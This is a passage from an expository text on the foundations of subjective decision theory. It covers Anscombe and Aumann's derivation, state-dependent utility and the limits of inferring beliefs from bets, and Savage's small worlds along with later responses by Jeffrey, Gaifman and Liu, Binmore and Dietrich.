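The drawback is that the derivation assumes some probabilities without explaining them, as Anscombe and Aumann openly accept. They hold that "probability" has two senses, one of them physical and measurable by the proportion of successes in repeated trials, and they set out to define the personal sense in terms of the physical one. Someone who thinks, with de Finetti, that all probability is personal will reject that starting point. Such a person might still use the proof by treating the roulette wheel as a device whose numbers they find equally probable, which is close to Savage's use of a coin.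 The theory also assumes expected utility for roulette lotteries. Allais's gambles are all roulette lotteries, so anyone who sticks to Allais's preferences violates that assumption.

Another drawback is the number of imaginary options the bettor must rank. *A Single-Stage Approach to Anscombe and Aumann's Expected Utility* (Sarin and Wakker, 1997) gives an example with three horses. A bettor can stake a dollar on the first horse for a net gain of $9, stake a dollar on the second for a net gain of $1, or stay out. His possible results are $9, $1, $0 and −$1. Anscombe and Aumann require him to rank all 81 ways of assigning these results to the three horses, 78 of which he was not considering, including an act that yields $9 whichever horse wins. He must also rank every way of assigning roulette lotteries to the horses.

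Sarin and Wakker need considerably fewer imaginary acts, though they still need the roulette wheel. They use only the roulette lotteries and six simple bets, each of which pays $1 on one or two of the horses and loses $1 otherwise. In their version, an act gives prizes, not lotteries. The person matches each bet with a chance at roulette, and the matches must meet two conditions. First, the chance that matches "horse 1 or horse 2" must be the sum of the chances that match each horse. Second, any act must be as good as the roulette lottery that gives the same prizes with the matching chances. These conditions come close to restating the conclusion. Sarin and Wakker anticipate this objection and offer a second version based on dominance.

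Mixtures are also useful to people who reject the theory. Ellsberg's urn contains red and black balls in an unknown ratio. A person who is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black may prefer to let a fair coin choose the colour, since he then has an even chance of winning whichever ball is drawn. This preference violates independence. David Schmeidler (1989), as Bastianello and Vergopoulos recount, used it to define ambiguity aversion, and derived a rival theory by requiring independence only among acts that cannot hedge one another.

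### The same choices with different probabilities

The person in the example has a probability of 0.3 for horse A and 0.7 for horse B, and he values a prize equally whichever horse wins. Now imagine a second person, who thinks A has a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4. Prizes mean less to him if A wins, when their utility is only half of u, and more if B wins, when it is 1.75 times u. He values the horse lottery [R, T] at

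0.6 × ½u(R) + 0.4 × 1.75u(T) = 0.3u(R) + 0.7u(T).

This is the first person's formula, so the two people rank every act the same way. We could not tell them apart by offering them bets, even though one thinks A will probably lose and the other thinks A will probably win.

Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a general method that works for probabilities other than 0.6. If preferences fit expected utility with a probability p(s) above zero for each state s, they also fit it with any other probabilities q(s) above zero, provided the utilities in each state are multiplied by p(s)/q(s). The products of probability and utility stay the same, and so do the choices.

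The theorems of Savage and of Anscombe and Aumann are still correct, but they establish only that a single probability fits the preferences when the utility must be the same in every state. Monotonicity does not guarantee such a utility, because it concerns only how the person ranks lotteries within each state, and halving all the utilities in a state leaves that ranking unchanged. P3 and P4 have the same limitation. A constant act gives the same prize in every state by definition, but treating the prize as equally valuable in every state is a convention that the postulates do not imply.

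### The picnic and the operation

The postulates do exclude some kinds of state-dependence. P3 rules out the preference in Savage's picnic example, where the choice between a bathing suit and a tennis racket depends on the place. Savage's remedy is to replace the two objects with fuller descriptions of what the person really cares about, such as a swim with friends or sitting on a beach with a useless racket. The person's ranking of those need not change with the location. But the theory then needs acts that nobody could perform, such as one that provides a swim at the tennis courts.

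Robert Aumann described a harder case in a letter to Leonard Savage dated 8 January 1971, which the economist Jacques Drèze printed in 1987. A man's wife is gravely ill and must have an operation that will either cure or kill her. He may think the chances are even and still prefer a bet that pays if she lives, because money would mean little to him without her. Under Savage's method, this preference would imply that he thinks she is more likely to live than die.

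Savage replied that he had long been aware of such difficulties, in a confused way, and thought them serious, but would live with them until something better came along. He was willing to stretch ordinary language to keep the framework, and suggested that it should make sense to say one would not mind being hanged so long as it did no damage to one's health or reputation. The husband would likewise have to imagine enjoying $100 after his wife's death just as he would have with her alive.

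Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, analyzes four ways the husband might react to his wife's death. The bets pay between $0 and $100, and if she lives, his utility for $x is x.

| Reaction to her death | Utility of $x if she dies | His probability that she dies | Result of Savage's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| He becomes cautious | √x | 1/2 | P4 fails, and his bets give no consistent order of events |
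| He renounces wealth | −x | 1/3 | P3 fails, and her death ranks below an impossible event |
| Nothing matters to him | The same for every x | 1/2 | All postulates hold, and her death gets probability 0 |
| He enjoys everything half as much | x/2 | 1/2 | All postulates hold, and her death gets probability 1/3 |

P4 fails for the cautious husband when he chooses between a bet on her death and a bet on some event that has probability 0.1 and can happen only if she lives. For a prize of $100, the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 and the other bet is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he takes the other bet. For a prize of $9, the bet on her death is worth 1.5 and the other bet 0.9, so he switches. This reversal violates P4, so an observer would notice that something was wrong. In the last two rows, by contrast, the husband's choices satisfy every postulate, and the method gives a definite but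 false answer. Baccelli concludes that when a person's choices satisfy the postulates, all we can safely infer about their beliefs is that they give positive probability to every event that is not null.

The same thing can happen without any change of mood. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed this in 1990 with two currencies, and Baccelli has a version with two states. With dollars and euros as the currencies, suppose a dollar will be worth one euro in the first state and half a euro in the second, and a person is indifferent between getting a dollar in the first state and getting a dollar in the second. If the value of a dollar is the same in both states, he thinks each state has probability 1/2. But the same two bets can be described as one euro in the first state and half a euro in the second. If the value of a euro is the same in both states, and utility is proportional to the amount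 of money, he thinks the first state has probability 1/3 and the second 2/3. The probabilities an observer infers therefore depend on which currency the observer uses to describe the consequences.

### Does it matter?

Someone who only wants to predict or guide choices can reply that the convention is harmless. Edi Karni, an economist who has worked on the problem for decades, observes that it "lacks choice-behavioral implications" (quoted in Baccelli). The reply still holds when the person learns something. Suppose he gets evidence that is twice as likely if A is going to win as if B is. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the weights on A and B changes from 0.3/0.7 to 0.6/0.7, whether he started with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 or with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the adjusted utilities.

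The convention matters when someone wants to know the probability itself. Baccelli supposes that the husband is a surgeon and that his wife wants his professional opinion before she agrees to the operation. If he is the man who would enjoy everything half as much if she died, the probability of survival inferred from his bets is 2/3, while he actually thinks it is 1/2. She could make a fatal decision by relying on the inferred figure. State-independence is not a harmless default either, since economists who study insurance routinely assume that the value of money depends on a person's health. In *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, Karni objects that assuming state-independence in order to separate probability from utility "entails substantial loss of generality".

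### Ways to recover the belief

The two bettors' choices among bets over a fixed set of states are identical, so telling them apart requires other information. Karni, Schmeidler and Karl Vind (1983) get it by asking what each person would prefer if the states had certain stated probabilities. Suppose the horses had even chances. The first bettor, who values prizes equally in both states, would be indifferent between a prize on A and a prize on B. For the second, a prize on A would be worth 0.5 × ½u = 0.25u and a prize on B 0.5 × 1.75u = 0.875u, so he would much prefer the prize on B. Dividing the weights in the second bettor's actual choices by the weights in his hypothetical ones gives 0.3/0.25 = 1.2 for A and 0.7/0.875 = 0.8 for B. These are in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4, which matches the probabilities he assigns to A and B.

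Karni and Schmeidler's *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), which generalizes a 1980 working paper, uses a richer set of hypothetical choices. The person also ranks lotteries over pairs of a state and a prize, such as "A wins and he gets $100". Both rankings must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and they must agree within each state. His ranking of the lotteries over pairs determines how much a prize is worth to him in one state compared with another, and his ranking of ordinary acts then determines his probabilities.

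Nobody can actually offer these lotteries, because a person who thinks A has a 0.6 chance of winning cannot choose an option in which A's chance is 0.5. He can only say what he would prefer, and Savage used bets to avoid relying on such statements. Baccelli argued in 2017 that every complete solution must go beyond choices in this way.

Drèze tried to keep relying on choices by letting the person influence which state occurs. In *Espérance morale avec risque moral*, the person picks an act and also, unobserved, a strategy that affects the state, which economists call moral hazard. For example, if a wheel is to decide which of two bets the horse's own jockey holds, he will want it to spin before the race so that he knows how hard to ride. Drèze therefore weakens the reversal-of-order axiom.

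Suppose the jockey values prizes equally in both states and can either leave A's chance at 0.3 or raise it to 0.5 by riding hard, which he doesn't mind doing. An observer can then no longer describe him with the second bettor's utilities, which are half of u if A wins and 1.75 times u if B wins. For bets on which he rides normally, that description needs probabilities of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for A and 0.7/1.75 = 0.4 for B, which add up to 1. For bets on which he rides hard, it needs 0.5/0.5 = 1 for A and 0.5/1.75, or about 0.29, for B, which add up to more than 1. Because he can choose between two chances, only equal utilities fit all his bets. More generally, Baccelli shows that ruling out every such alternative requires the person to be able to bring about as many linearly independent probability distributions as there are states. This takes a lot of influence over the states, and few people have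 any over an election or the weather.

In their survey, Drèze and Rustichini conclude that choices do not identify probabilities when the person has no influence over the states. Baccelli disputes this in a 2019 reappraisal. The jockey calculation requires only that he evaluate different acts with different probabilities, and people can do that for other reasons. For example, someone might be unsure whether A's chance is 0.3, 0.5 or something in between, and judge each act by its worst case. He then values a bet on A as if A's chance were 0.3 and a bet on B as if A's chance were 0.5, and the same arithmetic rules out the second bettor's utilities. So a person who violates P2, as Ellsberg's choosers do, may reveal more about his beliefs than a person who satisfies all seven postulates.

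Baccelli thinks this does little to help anyone who hopes to infer beliefs from choices. The argument must assume that the value of a prize does not depend on the act that delivers it, and choices cannot confirm that any more than they can confirm Savage's convention. The range from 0.3 to 0.5 may reflect a dislike of unknown odds as well as an opinion about the horse. For someone who maximizes expected utility and does not influence the states, choices still do not identify the probabilities.

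## Small worlds and impossible acts

Every calculation so far has started from a finished list of states and prizes. Savage describes the difficulty of drawing up such a list with two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". His theory follows the first, but taken literally, that proverb would require people to plan their whole lives in advance, and he says nobody could plan even a picnic or play a game of chess that way. In practice, people wait until a decision arises and then mark off a problem small enough to think through in full. Savage calls such a problem a small world, and the full description behind it the grand world.

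A small world ignores some distinctions between states without leaving any states out. Suppose the grand world is a dozen eggs, one of them brown, and each egg may be good or rotten. Someone who cares only about the brown egg can use a small world with two states, good and rotten, each of which stands for 2,048 states of the dozen. Savage had no rule for choosing a small world and thought it a matter of judgment and experience, but he tried to work out what a satisfactory one would have to be like.

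### Jones and the two cars

Jones can buy a sedan for $1,000, buy a convertible for $1,000, or keep the money. Even these seemingly certain results depend on things he doesn't know. How much he enjoys the convertible depends on whether he gets a long vacation somewhere warm. If someone in his family falls ill, he may wish he had kept the money, and if prices rise sharply, he will be glad he spent it. Owning the convertible is therefore an act in the grand world, with different results in different states. Even winning nothing in a lottery is an act in this sense, since the loser's future is still uncertain. Savage suspects that no real example comes close to being a consequence in the strict sense.

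Savage therefore defines a small-world consequence as a grand-world act. For instance, a lottery ticket gives its holder a car, $1,000 or nothing, depending on the number drawn. The holder values each prize by its expected utility in the grand world, using his grand-world probability P. Savage then asks whether the seven postulates, applied only to small-world choices, would also yield P.

P1 and P2 carry over from the grand world automatically, and so does P7 if the small world has finitely many consequences. The other four can fail. P3 fails, for example, if Jones prefers the convertible given a warm vacation and the sedan otherwise. Savage thinks that a somewhat larger small world, such as one that includes a long series of coin tosses, will usually satisfy all seven. He calls a small world that satisfies all seven a pseudo-microcosm. It has its own probability, Q, and is a true microcosm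 only if Q agrees with P on every small-world event.

### Two probabilities for the same event

Take two small-world consequences g and h, where h is the better one. A bet on event B gives h if B obtains and g otherwise. With E for expected utility in the grand world, the bet is worth

E(g) + E(h − g | B)P(B).

The second term is what the bet adds to having g for certain. Dividing it by what h for certain would add gives Savage's formula:

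Q(B) = E(h − g | B)P(B) / E(h − g).

An event can thus have a high Q because it is probable or because the prize is worth more there than elsewhere.

Savage's example is a square with sides of length 1. A grand-world state is a point in the square, and the probability P of a region is its area. The small world records only how far to the left or right the point lies, so each of its states is a vertical line. The prizes are nothing, worth 0, and various multiples of a single prize h, whose value may change from point to point. Suppose h is worth 3 on the left half and 1 on the right half, for an average of 2. Then

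Q(left half) = (3 × 0.5)/2 = 0.75,

although P(left half) = 0.5. The person would even be indifferent between betting on the leftmost third of the square and betting on the remaining two thirds. As with the husband who enjoys everything half as much, P4 gives no warning, because doubling the prize doubles its value everywhere.

In any pseudo-microcosm, the grand-world expected utility of a prize also works as its small-world utility, which mildly surprised Savage. Here that utility is 2 for h. With Q's probability of 0.75, a bet on the left half is worth 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, which is its true value. Combining the true probability of 0.5 with the average value of 2 would give 1, which is too low. Q therefore gives the right choices inside the small world, but it becomes misleading when someone treats it as the person's opinion or applies it to a problem with different prizes.

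For Q and P to agree, the difference in expected utility between any two small-world consequences must be the same given every small-world event that is not null. In the square, the difference between h and nothing is 3 given the left half but 1 given the right half. In a pseudo-microcosm, it is enough for one pair of unequally good consequences to pass this test. But Savage saw no way to apply the test "without taking the grand world much too seriously". Jones would have to know what a car is worth to him in the circumstances that the small world was supposed to let him ignore. Two prizes that each had the same value in every grand-world state would pass automatically, but after a conversation with Francesco Brambilla, Savage reluctantly accepted that the idea of such prizes also takes the grand world seriously.

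Savage nevertheless thought the danger of being misled by a pseudo-microcosm "remote", though he called the lack of a usable test "ground for caution". In some cases the condition clearly seems to hold. The numbers drawn from a lottery drum have no bearing on the rest of an ordinary person's life, so a car is worth the same to him whichever number comes up. The condition is much less convincing for an operation, an election or a recession, which can change what a car or $1,000 is worth, and those are the events for which people most need probabilities.

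Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, whose example of two currencies raised the same difficulty, trace the gap between P and Q to the choice of which acts to treat as constant. The act h is constant in the small world, because the person gets the same prize on every vertical line, but not in the grand world, where its value varies. Let k be a prize worth 1 at every point of the square. The same person's preferences then yield a probability of 0.5 for the left half when the prize is k and 0.75 when it is h. Savage treats P as the correct probability only because he assumes state-independent utility in the grand world, so a more detailed description of the world does not by itself bring an observer closer to what the person believes.

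### Acts that nobody could perform

More detail can also make a consequence impossible in some states, as with "a convertible and a warm vacation" or a swim at the tennis courts. Savage's theory still requires the person to rank every function from states to consequences, whether or not anyone could carry it out. The omelet problem has two states and six consequences, which makes 36 acts, and the cook can perform only three of them. One of the others produces a good six-egg omelet even if the sixth egg is rotten.

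Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, grant that the cook can imagine such a miracle, but object that he has to take it seriously enough to rank it alongside his real options. In another of their examples, a traveller decides to fly to a nearby city. Arriving by plane at the scheduled time is possible if the flight leaves but impossible if the airline cancels it. Savage still needs a constant act that has this consequence in both states, because he compares consequences by comparing constant acts.

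Gaifman and Liu show that two constant acts are enough, provided the person prefers one to the other. The derivation of probability uses only bets that yield the better consequence or the worse one. The better consequence has a utility of 1 and the worse one a utility of 0. The person can then compare any other consequence with these two in the states where it can occur. For example, if the cook finds that, given a good sixth egg, a six-egg omelet is exactly as good as a 0.8 chance of the better consequence and a 0.2 chance of the worse one, the omelet's utility is 0.8. He never has to consider making it with a rotten egg.

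But their theorem covers only acts with finitely many consequences, and it assigns no utility to a consequence that no act could produce on a non-null event. They think this is an acceptable tradeoff, since real decisions involve a finite number of options and results. They also drop an assumption that Savage found peculiar, that the union of any infinite sequence of events is an event. Without it, P6 still yields a unique probability but no longer guarantees that the world divides into two events with a probability of exactly 1/2 each.

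Two difficulties remain. Each of the two constant consequences must have the same value in every state, so the probability depends on the same convention as before. And the person must rank any act that matches one act if an event occurs and another if it doesn't. If one act might lead to war and another to peace, he must rank an act that produces war if a coin lands heads and peace if it lands tails, though he is sure no coin could have this effect.

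### Ranking propositions instead

Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and the mathematician Ethan Bolker avoided such combinations by having the person rank propositions. "I break the egg into the bowl" is a proposition, and so is "the egg is rotten". The desirability U of a proposition is an average over the different ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. If X and Y cannot both be true,

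U(X or Y) = [P(X)U(X) + P(Y)U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

The cook can rank breaking the egg into the bowl by averaging over the cases where the egg is good and where it is rotten. He doesn't need to rank a six-egg omelet made with a rotten egg, because he is certain it will not happen.

The ranking can reveal probabilities without any bets. Suppose X and Y each have desirability 1, and a third proposition Z, incompatible with both, has desirability 0 and probability 0.2. If X has probability 0.2 and Y has probability 0.6, then "X or Z" has desirability 0.5 and "Y or Z" has desirability 0.75. The person prefers "Y or Z", which shows that he thinks Y is more probable than X.

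In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, a person's own acts are propositions, so he can assign them probabilities. Savage's framework does not allow this because it separates acts from states. The forum essay *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* argues that this difference makes the Jeffrey–Bolker framework better suited to agents that are part of the world they reason about.

The main drawback is that the ranking usually fits more than one assignment of probabilities. For example, A and not-A might each have a probability of 0.5, with desirabilities of 1 and −1. We can multiply every proposition's probability by 1 + U/2, where U is its original desirability, and divide its desirability by the same factor. A then has a probability of 0.75 and a desirability of 2/3, and not-A has 0.25 and −2. The ranking of all propositions stays the same as long as none started with a desirability of −2 or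 less. The probabilities become unique if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit, or if the person also states directly which propositions he thinks more probable. The second option requires asking him about his beliefs, which Savage had introduced bets to avoid.

### What a small-world analysis can claim

The philosopher James Joyce keeps small worlds but requires coarse and fine descriptions of a problem to agree. As Thoma and Weisberg explain in *Risk writ large* (2017), this means setting the utility of each coarse outcome equal to the weighted average of the finer outcomes it contains. In the square, winning h on the left half and winning h on the right half then count as separate outcomes, worth 3 and 1. A bet on the left half is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so both its value and the probability used are correct. But the utility of h now varies with the event, so bets with h as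 the prize no longer measure probability. The person also needs some idea of the finer outcomes and their probabilities, and Savage could not find a way to do without this knowledge.

The requirement does favour expected utility over some of its rivals. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, designed to permit choices like those in Allais's example, starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. Thoma and Weisberg square this probability. A gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2 is then worth (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. Treating the two lower outcomes as one, with its own risk-weighted value of 1/4, reduces the gamble's value to 4/9. Under expected utility, the gamble is worth 1 either way.

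Buchak accepts that her theory therefore applies only to fully described outcomes. Thoma and Weisberg reply that even a "safe" million dollars is then a gamble, because the winner's life may still go well or badly. They replace each prize in a version of Allais's gambles with a bell curve of possible lives. Even with a narrow curve, her theory ranks the risky gamble above the million (0.900 against 0.887) and no longer produces Allais's pattern. The pattern returns with a still narrower curve, but such a curve assumes people are almost certain that nothing in their lives could offset a million dollars.

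Glenn Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, gives up more of Savage's claim. He holds that people construct their probabilities, their preferences and the small world itself in the course of an analysis. An expected-utility calculation is then an argument by analogy, which compares the person's problem to a gambler's in a pure game of chance. The best support for this view is Savage's own choice of a lottery as the case where a small world is safe. The analogy is close when the uncertain events don't affect what the prizes are worth, and it weakens as those events matter more to the rest of the person's life. On Shafer's account, the analogy may fail and another argument may be better, so a person who rejects the calculation need not be irrational. The person may also have no existing probability for the calculation to uncover.

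Ken Binmore accepts the theory, but only for small worlds. The postulates require only consistency, which Binmore argues in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017) matters because it helps people test their gut feelings. They make snap judgments about what they would believe if various things happened, look for conflicts, and revise the judgments until none are left, much as Savage did with Allais's gambles. This works only if they can consider in advance everything they might learn. Newton could not have allowed for the discovery that velocities near the speed of light do not simply add. When something unforeseen happens, Binmore thinks it sensible to reconsider everything rather than just update old probabilities by Bayes' rule.

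Binmore gives up the claim that Savage's theory is the only rational way to make every decision. He presents this restriction as Savage's own, but Savage objected to large worlds because no human being could carry out the analysis, and he wrote that using the larger of two worlds does no harm in principle. The restriction also doesn't close the gap between P and Q, since a person may survey every state in a small world and still value the prizes more in some states than in others. Every other method of making decisions has to simplify too. In *The small world's problem is everyone's problem* (Greco, 2023), the philosopher Daniel Greco accuses supporters of a rival psychological theory of a double standard, because they fault probabilistic methods for failing in the grand world but judge their own theory by how it handles small ones.

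Franz Dietrich tries to extend the theory to people whose small world changes. His example in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich, 2018) is a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island. The planner may have overlooked tsunamis, or he may have considered them without distinguishing the directions they could come from. Dietrich gives him a separate set of states and outcomes for each level of awareness, and proves that six axioms lead him to maximize expected utility at every level. When his awareness changes, the utilities of outcomes he already recognized can change only in their zero point and unit. The probabilities of events he already recognized keep the same ratios, and some probabilities never change. If awareness is fixed, the axioms reduce to Savage's.

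Suppose the planner gives an earthquake a probability of 0.1, a storm 0.2 and no disaster 0.7. He then thinks of tsunamis and gives them 0.1, so the other three probabilities must shrink to 0.09, 0.18 and 0.63. The rule does not determine the 0.1 for a tsunami. It also forbids the kind of rethinking Binmore has in mind, in which an unforeseen possibility leads someone to change his mind about which of two familiar events is more probable. A planner who realizes he overlooked tsunamis might reasonably suspect that he had not thought hard enough about earthquakes either.
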